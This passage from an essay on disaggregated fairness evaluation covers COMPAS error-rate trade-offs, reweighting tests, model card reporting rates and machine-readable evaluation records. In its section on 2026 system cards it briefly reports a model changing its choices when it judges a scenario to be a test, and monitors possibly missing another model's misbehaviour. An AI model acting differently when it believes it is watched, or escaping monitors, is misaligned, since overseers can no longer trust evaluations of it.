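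Rearranging gives (1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. In the example, x is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This arithmetic settled part of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

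Both were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so with equal false discovery rates, the other error rates could not all be equal. Chouldechova estimates that equalizing the false positive rates as well would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The base rates are open to doubt. The data record who came to police attention again, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every figure in the dispute could be misleading.

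A similar argument arose over chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* studied how often models wrongly classify patients from under-served groups as healthy. A reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022), argued that the same pattern of error rates could come from differences in age and in how common each disease was, or from doctors underdiagnosing some groups when they made the labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that groups with more false positives tended to have fewer false negatives. Groups A and B also show this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that a model is worse at reading one group's X-rays.

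The share of positive cases a model catches and its AUC are independent of the base rate only if positive cases look alike in every group and negative cases do too. In the example above, the AUC is 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B, although the scores are calibrated in both. A gap in these metrics therefore doesn't show that something besides base rates is involved, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), for example, found patient groups in which a model caught from 10% to 98% of the positive cases, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.89, and concluded that base rates alone could not account for this.

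### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

For a given set of inputs, the best possible predictor is one whose score always equals the true probability of a positive outcome. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine whether such a predictor would perform equally well in every group. They distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ:

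| Type of difference | In plain words | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariate shift** | The groups have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | One group is older, but a 70-year-old has the same risk in both |
| **Outcome shift** | The groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs mean a different risk | One group breathes more polluted air, which nobody recorded |
| **Label shift** | The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | A lung infection is spreading in one city |
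| **Presentation shift** | The condition is equally common but looks different | A rash is harder to see on dark skin |

Covariate shift and outcome shift apply when the inputs help cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. Label shift and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease causes visible changes on an X-ray.

Under any of these conditions, even the best possible predictor may perform better for one group than another, because some cases remain uncertain even when their probabilities are exactly right. The predictor will be right about 99% of the time on cases with a score of 0.99 and half the time on cases with a score of 0.5, so it will be less accurate in a group with more uncertain cases. Collecting more data of the same kind can't change this, but a more informative input, such as a better scan, could.

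### Testing an explanation by reweighting

If a different mix of cases caused the gap, then giving the whole population the group's mix should reproduce the group's result. Pfohl and colleagues turn this idea into a test, which they call controlled evaluation:

1. Choose a control variable: the inputs, the correct labels or the model's scores.
2. Weight every case in the whole test set by the probability that a case with that value belongs to the group.
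3. Calculate the metric on the weighted test set.
4. Subtract the result from the group's own result. If the difference is close to zero, the control variable accounts for the gap.

In the example, groups A and B together have 700 high scores, 200 of them from group B, and 1,300 low scores, 800 of them from group B. Weighting each high-scoring case by 200/700 and each low-scoring case by 800/1,300 gives the whole population group B's mix of scores. The population's false negative rate then rises from 32% to 50%, the same as group B's. The mix of scores therefore accounts for the gap. If a gap had remained, the same score would have meant a different risk in group B than in group A.

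Which variable to control for depends on how the developer believes the groups differ. If the model doesn't use group membership as an input, controlling for its inputs removes the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the labels removes it under label shift. Neither control is guaranteed to remove the gap under outcome or presentation shift.

Pfohl and colleagues checked this on simulated data, where they knew how the groups differed. They generated 70,000 cases for each type of shift, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for inputs also worked when the groups overlapped so little that the inputs revealed which group a case came from.

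They then used census survey records from California, divided by race and ethnicity, for two prediction tasks. One was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people in the data. The other was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Coverage ranged from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

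For income, differences in inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the performance gaps, and adding race as an input improved the model's predictions only slightly. For health insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race improved predictions in nearly every group. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of being insured apparently differed by race. A developer could look for the missing information, such as a factor that affects who enrols. Because nobody knows the true causes in these data, the experiment shows how to use the method but can't confirm that its explanations are right.

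### How the test can mislead

Controlled evaluation can make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose developers train a model almost entirely on people under 40, and it does badly on older people of every race. If one racial group is older than the others, the model will be less accurate for that group, and controlling for age will remove the gap. Age does explain the gap, but the developers could still fix the problem by collecting data on older people. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't separate errors due to poor fit from those that even the best predictor would make. Controlling for the scores has a similar weakness, since a poor model with serious fairness problems can still pass.

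Selection bias can make both the ordinary results table and the controlled version misleading. In one of the simulations, positive cases had a 50% chance of entering the data if they came from one group but only 25% if they came from the other. Negative cases from either group had an 80% chance. Among people whose true risk is 50%, about 38% of those who enter the data are positive in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that fits these data perfectly will understate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. If the test data come from the same source, the model will look well calibrated, and no reweighting of those data will reveal the error.

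Selection is less harmful when it depends only on the inputs or the group, because a well-fitted model that uses both will still give the right probabilities for the full population. Developers therefore need to know how cases entered the data, and especially whether selection depended on the outcome.

### Gaps and unfairness

Some researchers treat a gap as unfair by definition. The study of underdiagnosis defines bias as a difference in performance between groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) attributes unequal results to sparse data, skewed datasets or modelling decisions. This explanation excludes gaps that even the best possible predictor would have.

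Treating every gap as a fault can lead to bad fixes. The developer of the model for groups A and B could equalise the false negative rates by ignoring three in eight of the high scores in group A. The model would then miss half of the positive cases in each group. Its accuracy in group A would fall from 80% to 69%, and nobody in group B would be better off.

A gap can still do harm after it has been explained. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and one group's false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher than another's. By Chouldechova's calculation, people in that group who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.4 months longer than their counterparts in the other group. The difference in base rates may explain the gap, but it doesn't justify the extra time in prison.

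Sometimes other differences between the groups explain only part of a gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk COMPAS rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova controlled for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Confounding may not account for all of that reduction, because if police arrest one group more readily, controlling for criminal record can also remove some of the unfairness.

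Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Pfohl and colleagues likewise say it depends on how decisions affect people. A hospital could reasonably use the model for groups A and B to decide whom to examine first, but not whom to send home.

Accuracy tables also leave out some harms. Barocas and colleagues mention outputs that stereotype or demean people, or erase a group. An image generator could produce equally sharp and relevant pictures for every prompt and still draw every nurse as a woman. Evaluators have to test for such harms separately.

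### What to state beside a gap

Grother and colleagues complain that reports on face recognition often mention "accuracy" without saying which error they mean. They recommend stating the system's purpose, the stage where the difference arose, the type of error, the threshold, the affected group, the consequences of an error and any way to correct it. They also want to know whether the system is slower or harder to use for some groups, which an error rate doesn't measure if people eventually get through.

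A model card should add each group's base rate, the source of the labels and the way cases entered the test set. If the developer thinks that something other than the model caused the gap, the card should give the evidence and show the results both with and without the control. If nobody has investigated the cause, it should say so. For the model in the example, supposing that it screens hospital patients for a disease, the note might read:

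> At a threshold of 0.5, the model misses 50% of patients with the disease in group B and 20% in group A. The disease affects 32% of group B and 50% of group A in our test data. Scores are calibrated in both groups, and the gap comes from the different mix of scores in each group. The labels come from hospital records, and we have not checked whether doctors test both groups equally often. In either group, a patient with a low score has a 20% chance of having the disease, so a low score should not rule out the disease.

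## What published model cards report

A note like the one above would be unusual in a published model card. Most cards give no test results, and those that do usually give only overall scores.

### Hugging Face in 2022

Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website that shows a model's card on the model's own page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the site as it stood in October 2022. Only 42.8% of the 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to find out which sections developers had filled in:

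| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained their models, but few described how well the models worked. Popular models had fuller cards, though more than half of the top 100 still lacked an evaluation section. The shares of cards with evaluation and limitations sections were also falling.

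Liang and colleagues then used software to sort the sentences in each section by topic. The software found results, such as accuracy scores, in 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share is probably higher, because developers often put results in tables instead of sentences. The results tended to be overall scores for a whole test set. The researchers didn't count the cards with results by group, but their share is unlikely to exceed the 15.4% of cards that have an evaluation section and is probably far lower.

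### Hugging Face in 2024

Hugging Face had 700,072 models by June 2024. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a 2025 conference paper by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined the 456,545 that were public and ready to use. The researchers ran Hugging Face's own scanner on the cards, discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed", and counted models without a card as undocumented. About 15.9% of the models had an evaluation section, 2.2% had a section on risks, biases and limitations, 0.7% reported carbon emissions, and about 0.1% had all three.

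The 2022 figure for limitations, 17.4%, is a share of cards, while the later 2.2% is a share of models, so the fall doesn't mean that developers stopped writing about limitations. As a share of all models, the 2022 figure would be about 7.5%. Placeholder text probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, since Chakraborti and colleagues found far less real risk documentation once they had removed it. For evaluation, the same conversion gives 6.6% in 2022, so the later 15.9% may be a real improvement, or it may only reflect the decision to leave out unusable models.

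Chakraborti and colleagues also examined whether developers who test their models are more open about the risks. They used 7,092 models with a known size and public training data. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently a slip.) Of these models, 23.2% had an evaluation section in their card and 7.9% documented risks. In a regression that adjusted for team size, popularity, age and other characteristics, the odds that a card documented risks were 2.5 times as high if it also reported an evaluation.

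Conscientious developers may simply fill in the whole template, which would explain why cards that report testing also tend to describe risks. Testing might also make developers more aware of risks, but that wouldn't explain why the odds of describing risks were 8.8 times as high if the card reported carbon emissions, since measuring electricity use reveals little about bias.

### High scores and missing risks

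Some of these models had also entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked language models by their average score on six tests of subjects such as school science and mathematics. All 789 entrants in the sample therefore had test results, but only 8.7% had risk documentation. Each one-standard-deviation increase in score was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having it, which would reduce an 8.7% chance to about 4.3%.

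The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Risks were documented for only about 69 of the models, and the regression estimates the effects of 24 characteristics at once. That is fewer than three such models per characteristic, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten.

The sample is also unusual, because models with public training data and a known size make up less than 2% of the usable models on the site, and the leaderboard covers only language models. Chakraborti and colleagues checked whether a risk section existed but didn't judge its quality. They suggest that competition draws attention away from risks, which is plausible, but a comparison like this can't establish that the leaderboard caused the missing risk sections.

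### Reports from developers and outsiders

Most models on Hugging Face come from individuals, who may have little time for documentation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* instead covers general-purpose models, mostly from companies. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, of which 152 came entirely from outsiders. The researchers scored each source on seven topics, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental impact. The topic closest to disaggregated evaluation is *performance disparity*, where a model works less well for some groups or in some languages.

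A source scored 0 for a topic it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside papers by searching for these topics, so papers that ignored all of them were never counted, while developers' reports scored zero for each topic they left out. The scores for single companies are more useful. On performance disparity, Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.2, OpenAI 1.2, Meta 0.8 and Anthropic 0.7, while outside evaluations of each company's models averaged 3.0. Outsiders could evidently test these models for such gaps and report the results in detail.

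The study reports that developers have become less open over time, particularly about environmental costs and bias. Its quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models released, give these yearly averages:

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January to September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
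| Sensitive content | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Performance disparity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Environmental reporting declined substantially. The decline in bias reporting is smaller and less certain, because the last quarter's average, from 11 models, was 1.1. Reporting on performance disparity was poor from the start and hardly changed overall. It got worse at Google, which scored 3 for PaLM 2 in 2023 and 0 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and at Meta, which scored 2 for Llama 3 and 0 for Llama 4.

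The scores measure only how much a source reported, not whether the evaluation was sound. Outsiders can't make up for everything developers omit, because they mostly test popular American and Chinese models and can't find out how a company treated the people who labelled its data unless the company tells them.

### System cards in autumn 2026

AI companies now publish a long report called a *system card* with each major model. It deals mostly with capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, while Mitchell and colleagues had imagined model cards of one or two pages.

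The card's introduction states that "output quality varies by language", and about two pages near the end report two tests of performance in different languages. A seven-page section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, elections and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups. The benchmark does not measure how well the model performs for different groups of users. The table of contents lists no section on performance by users' age, gender or dialect.

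The cards break down some safety results, usually by the topic of the request. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives several examples. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quote results from the card for the newer Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks.

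| Model | Result | Broken down by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful requests than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances | Topic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | In longer conversations, better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations | Topic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly lower election integrity results than Opus 5, within the margin of error | Nothing |
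| Claude Mythos 5.1 | More right answers and more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5, with a slightly lower net score, within error bars | Type of answer |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a research task in time without the model | Scenario |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made | Nothing |
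| GPT-6 Astra | About half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing |

A single total for Opus 5.5's longer conversations could have hidden the decline on surveillance, which matters to a company planning to use the model in that field.

The card mentions a margin of error for two of the results but doesn't give its size. The participant counts are more helpful because readers can calculate an interval from them. For 13 of 16 participants, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 93%, so the card provides no good evidence that the two scenarios differed.

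OpenAI's total for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because, according to the system card, the model's "monitorability" is lower than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

On the 43% figure, cheema complains that the card's wording is confusing and that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic could start by reporting bad behaviour separately for transcripts with and without signs of this awareness, which would be a disaggregated evaluation with test awareness as the factor. The comparison would need care, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in how strongly they elicit misbehaviour.

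### Why developers report so little

In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes per card. Labeling a test set and measuring performance by group takes longer than that, so most of the work is in the testing.

Cost is a good explanation for hobbyists' limited reporting. Individuals contributed about 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues studied, and larger teams were more likely to document risks. Cost is a less convincing explanation for companies. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, industry reports averaged 0.7 on performance disparity, while academic reports averaged 1.6, even though academia presumably had less money. The study included few academic models, but a company that can produce a 200-page system card can afford to test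 more languages than it can cover in two pages.

Missing labels make it hard to report results for some factors. The product teams that Madaio and colleagues interviewed often had no demographic data, and developers of general-purpose models know even less about their users. One person interviewed for the social impact study said that no evaluations exist for some kinds of bias, which depend heavily on context. These gaps can explain why a card has no results by age or gender, but not why it has none by language, since a tester can translate a question without knowing who the user is. The study also counted 76 outside evaluations of performance disparity in OpenAI's models alone.

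Developers may also fear that the results would hurt them. One company interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. These statements are evidence of concern about reputation more than about lawsuits. The researchers interviewed only a few people, but their admissions are fairly believable because they are embarrassing.

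The Hugging Face figures are mixed on whether fear of liability discourages companies from documenting risks. Among the leaderboard models, the odds of risk documentation were 81% lower for those from companies, which would fit such a fear, but the full sample of 7,092 models showed no significant difference. Developers of popular models do seem comfortable with general disclaimers, which may protect them without showing users where the model fails. In the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not meant for production.

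Of the explanations, competition has the most direct support from inside the companies. An interviewee said that developers often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The leaderboard result has weaknesses, but it also supports this explanation.

On the other hand, better cards might attract users. Liang and colleagues added their 42 cards in two batches and compared weekly downloads for three weeks before and after. Downloads rose by 29% in the second batch (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in a control group. The first, larger batch showed no clear effect, possibly because the American Thanksgiving holiday fell in the weeks afterwards. These mixed results are weak evidence, and the experiment didn't test whether users reward reporting results by group. If the interviewee is right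 about what motivates companies, demands from large customers or legal requirements to publish results would do more to increase reporting than another template.

### Does the 2019 format fit general-purpose models?

Mitchell and colleagues' format depends on a model having an intended use. The developer of a smile detector can work out who will appear in the photographs, which conditions matter and which errors do the most harm. A general-purpose language model might draft a contract for one user and discuss a rash with another, so the relevant groups and errors change between conversations. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* notes that developers of such models often lack the knowledge of specific applications needed for a proper test.

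The results table would also get far longer, since four error rates for ten groups on 50 tasks make 2,000 numbers.

This is a reasonable objection to using the format unchanged for Claude or GPT-6, but it doesn't justify most of the thin cards on Hugging Face. When developers there filled in the section on uses, 58.2% described a particular function, such as generating tweets about Indian politics. A model that reads medical scans has an obvious use and obvious groups of patients to test, yet Chakraborti and colleagues found that models for medicine or finance were not significantly more likely than other models to document risks.

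Even for general-purpose models, some factors, such as language, matter in almost every use, so a developer could publish results for 20 languages and several dialects. It could also report results by group for a few common uses, such as medical advice. The companies that build products on the model would have to evaluate the other uses and groups. Unlike the model's developer, a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot knows which languages they speak and how old they are.

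## Evaluation reports as structured records

Most developers who publish test results present them in prose or tables for human readers. A *machine-readable* evaluation report stores the same facts in named fields, so a program can find the score, test set and model version without interpreting prose. Software can then compare results from many sources, reject records with impossible values, and update a leaderboard when a developer corrects a score. Omissions are also easier to notice than in prose because they leave empty fields.

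Meta's language model LLaMA 65B shows why the extra fields matter. It has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. Batzner and colleagues trace the difference to the *evaluation harness*, the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers. Someone who sees only the 63.7 can't tell that another harness would have produced a much lower score.

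### Hugging Face's metadata

A model card on Hugging Face is a text file, and developers can put a block of structured data at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation shows how the language model Yi-34B's score on ARC, a set of reasoning questions, looks in the older format for results:

| Field | Contents | Yi-34B example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The kind of work | Text generation |
| Dataset | Name and identifier of the test data | ai2_arc |
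| Metric | Name, type and value | AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot), 64.59 |
| Source | Where the result came from, with a link | Open LLM Leaderboard |

The example has the benchmark's name where the metric should be, so readers can't tell from the record that 64.59 is a percentage of correct answers. Another example, in Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, uses the field correctly, with "accuracy" as the metric and 0.9 as the value.

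Developers can also specify the dataset's configuration, split and exact version. ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards*, a copy of the specification, gives the French part of the Common Voice speech recordings as an example configuration. A developer could therefore report speech recognition results separately for French and German if the dataset already divides the recordings by language.

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer, simpler format that is still in development. Each model's results go into separate files, and Hugging Face automatically copies the scores to the benchmark's leaderboard.

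| Field | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset ID | Yes | A benchmark registered on the site |
| Task ID | Yes | A task that the benchmark's owner has defined |
| Value | Yes | The score |
| Dataset revision | No | The exact version of the test data |
| Date | No | When the test took place; otherwise, when someone added the file |
| Source | No | A link to logs or a paper, with a name and a user |
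| Notes | No | Free text about the setup, such as "no-tools" |
| Verification token | No | Cryptographic proof of how the test ran |

Anyone can propose a result for any model, and it carries a "community" badge until the model's owner accepts it. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source harness.

The newer format has no field for the metric, so software has to get the meaning of the value from somewhere else. The scale can also vary. The documentation's two examples have values of 20.90 and 0.412, presumably a percentage and a proportion, so comparing them directly would make one model look about fifty times better than the other.

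### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, the format from Batzner and colleagues, has more detailed fields for each result. Version 0.2.2 divides them roughly like this:

| Part of the record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Format version, record ID, time of creation | Time of the test |
| Source | Organisation, its relationship to the developer, and whether the result comes from a document or a direct run | Links |
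| Harness | Name and version, which may be "unknown" | Other details |
| Model | Name and ID | Developer, and the service or software that ran the model |
| Each result | Test name, dataset, score, and whether lower is better | Metric name, scale, standard error, confidence interval, settings |
| Individual cases | – | A companion file with prompts, answers and scores |

The "lower is better" field prevents readers from misinterpreting scores, since 0.31 may be a good score on a toxicity test but a poor one on a programming test.

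A metric's name is not always enough to compare scores. *Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 and 8.79 for the same model, Llama-2-7B, on the same text. The total prediction error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model processes, and the other divided it by the number of words. A researcher comparing models could mistake such a gap for a difference in quality.

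Before a record enters the shared database, software checks that the required fields are present and have the right type of value. Maintainers attach corrections to accepted records and never edit the records themselves. If two sources report different results, as they did for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

Batzner and colleagues deliberately kept the requirements light so that old and incomplete results would qualify. By 4 May 2026 the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, but many optional fields were empty:

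| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the data source | 96% |
| Metric ID | 77% |
| Number of test cases | 30% |
| Temperature, which controls how random the answers are | 23% |
| Limit on answer length | 23% |

These averages give equal weight to each of 31 source formats, which makes the database look better documented than it is. The service that ran the model appears in 27% of records by this method, but in less than 2% when every record counts equally. About 71% of the evaluation runs came from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often omit such details.

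### How Evaluation Cards assembles its records

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, build on this database. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, then made a website that collects results from many sources and points out what is missing. The site doesn't run any tests itself, as EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* explains. Its software assembles the records in five steps:

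1. **Import the data.** Results come from Every Eval Ever. Descriptions of benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that uses a language model to summarise papers and dataset pages. Public catalogues supply details about the models.
2. **Separate the results.** One imported record for GPT-4o contained scores on five benchmarks and their mean. The software turns it into six results and marks the mean as a summary, so that it doesn't count as a sixth benchmark.
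3. **Match the names.** "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" all need to lead to the same model. The software keeps the original name as well.
4. **Add the benchmark descriptions and calculate four signals,** which describe how well documented and comparable the results are.
5. **Publish pages** for each model, benchmark and developer.

Every score gets a place in a hierarchy with five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate it with a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH":

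| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A reader can therefore see that 0.994 is the accuracy on one part of one benchmark, and may not apply to mathematics in general.

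Name matching is the weakest step. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 examples each for models, metrics and benchmarks, and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, their scores will seem to conflict. A score reported by two organisations will seem to have only one source if the software treats their shared benchmark as two.

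### Four signals and two views

The four signals are reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability.

**Reproducibility** shows whether a record contains the basic settings needed to repeat a test. In the paper, these are the temperature and the limit on answer length. For tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, the record must also include the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. The software flags a result if any of these is missing.

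**Completeness** measures how much of a benchmark's documentation is available. It is the average over 28 fields:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Each s is 1 if the field has content and 0 if it is empty. A field with two of its four parts filled in gets 0.5.

**Provenance** shows who reported a score, whether anyone else has reported it too, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.

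**Comparability** applies when the same model has several scores on the same metric. The software flags them if

(highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum) > 0.05

It makes this comparison between different setups and between different reporters. The 5% threshold is the same for tests of every size. Two extra mistakes on a 30-question test change the score by 6.7 points and trigger the flag, though this could easily be chance. A real difference of four points on a 20,000-question test would not trigger it.

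Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings and explains differences in scores. For example, it shows that scores "diverge by 0.07" when the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt differ. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, describes a missing setting in plain language: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

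### What Evaluation Cards found

On 4 June 2026, the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 reported results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues report four main figures:

- **96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting.** This is 48,698 of 50,461 results, after the software had combined repeated reports of the same model, benchmark part and metric.
- **The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation.**
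- **98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had only one reporter.** There were 49,865 pairs.
- **51.9% of comparable scores from several organisations differed by more than the 5% threshold.** This is 94 of 181 groups of scores for the same model and metric.

Missing settings make a test harder to repeat, but 96.5% probably overstates how many organisations kept them secret. An importer can miss a setting that the evaluator published elsewhere. For example, the harness HELM saves the temperature in its run files, but a record copied from its public leaderboard may lack it. Developers still seem to report fewer settings than outsiders. For 180 pairs with results from both, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% on average.

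The 10.7% figure, or three fields out of 28, reflects the site's coverage more than how well the benchmarks are documented. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark probably had none. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. A benchmark without a description may have been documented thoroughly in a paper that the system hadn't yet summarised.

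Independent confirmation appears to be rare, even allowing for errors in matching names. It also varies by type of benchmark. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The disagreement between organisations is harder to interpret. Reuel and colleagues also report that 7.2% of all pairs with several reporters had at least one flagged difference. Many of those pairs probably had no metric in common, so 51.9% is the more relevant figure for someone comparing two reports of the same metric. But that figure comes from only 181 groups, and it depends heavily on how the software groups the scores. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Reuel and colleagues count 6 models with conflicting scores from different reporters, while the site's comparison page listed 82 of 172.

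Some conflicts may come from the matching. The paper's example for MMLU-Pro is "Llama 3.2", with scores of 20.9% and 61.8% from two organisations. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the organisations may have tested different ones.

The live site gave different figures on 11 November 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs it. Several definitions had changed too:

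| Measure | 4 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results with a missing setting | 96.5% of 50,461 | 78% of 134,652 | The site now checks every setup item that applies to a test |
| Documentation completeness | Median of 10.7% across benchmarks | Range of 7% to 93% | The site now averages over results, so benchmarks with many results count more |
| Different scores from different reporters | 51.9% of 181 groups | 21% | The site doesn't state the number of groups |
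| Different scores from different setups | No overall figure | 475 of 2,761 groups, or 17% | – |

Imports from a few well-documented sources could explain the drop from 96.5% to 78%, since the number of results had more than doubled. The drop therefore doesn't show that evaluators became more open over the summer. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* still says that about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, which fits the June figure but not the November one. The same guide advises researchers to cite the date of the data they used.

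### Which formats can hold results by group?

Two earlier proposals with similar names have different purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results, listing the types of input and output, the languages tested, scores on capability and safety benchmarks, outside risk assessments and the developer's notes. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 questions to describe an evaluation method, covering who made the test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. A factsheet for a benchmark could accompany results for any number of models.

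None of these formats has a proper field for a group of people:

| Format | Group and definition | Sample size | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, older | Only if the dataset has a separate configuration or split | No | No |
| Hugging Face, newer | Only as a separate task or in the notes | No | No |
| Every Eval Ever | Only in names or free text | Yes, optional | Yes, optional |
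| Evaluation Cards | Only as a benchmark split | If the imported record has it | If the imported record has it |
| EvalCards | No | No | No |
| Eval Factsheets | Can describe a test's groups, but not a model's results for them | For the test as a whole | No |

A benchmark's splits can serve as groups if its designers divided the cases by the attribute the reader cares about. Splits by natural language or programming language are common. But a split called "algebra" doesn't help a reader who wants results for older women, and a user can't create a split for them later without knowing which cases belong in it.

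Readers can easily mistake a list of groups for results by group. Dhar and colleagues' card for Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, names 63 languages but gives only one result for each benchmark, so a reader can't tell from it how well the model works in Swahili.

The research view on the Evaluation Cards site also shows a 95% interval around a model's average score on a benchmark. This interval measures how much scores vary between reports, not the sampling uncertainty of any one test, so it shouldn't go into a table of results by group.

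### Turning "92.7% accuracy" into a record

Suppose the company with the hiring model writes in its card that the model has "92.7% accuracy". In Hugging Face's newer format, the required fields would hold only a dataset, a task and 0.927. A more useful record would include the group results from the company's test. The names, dates and versions below are invented:

```yaml
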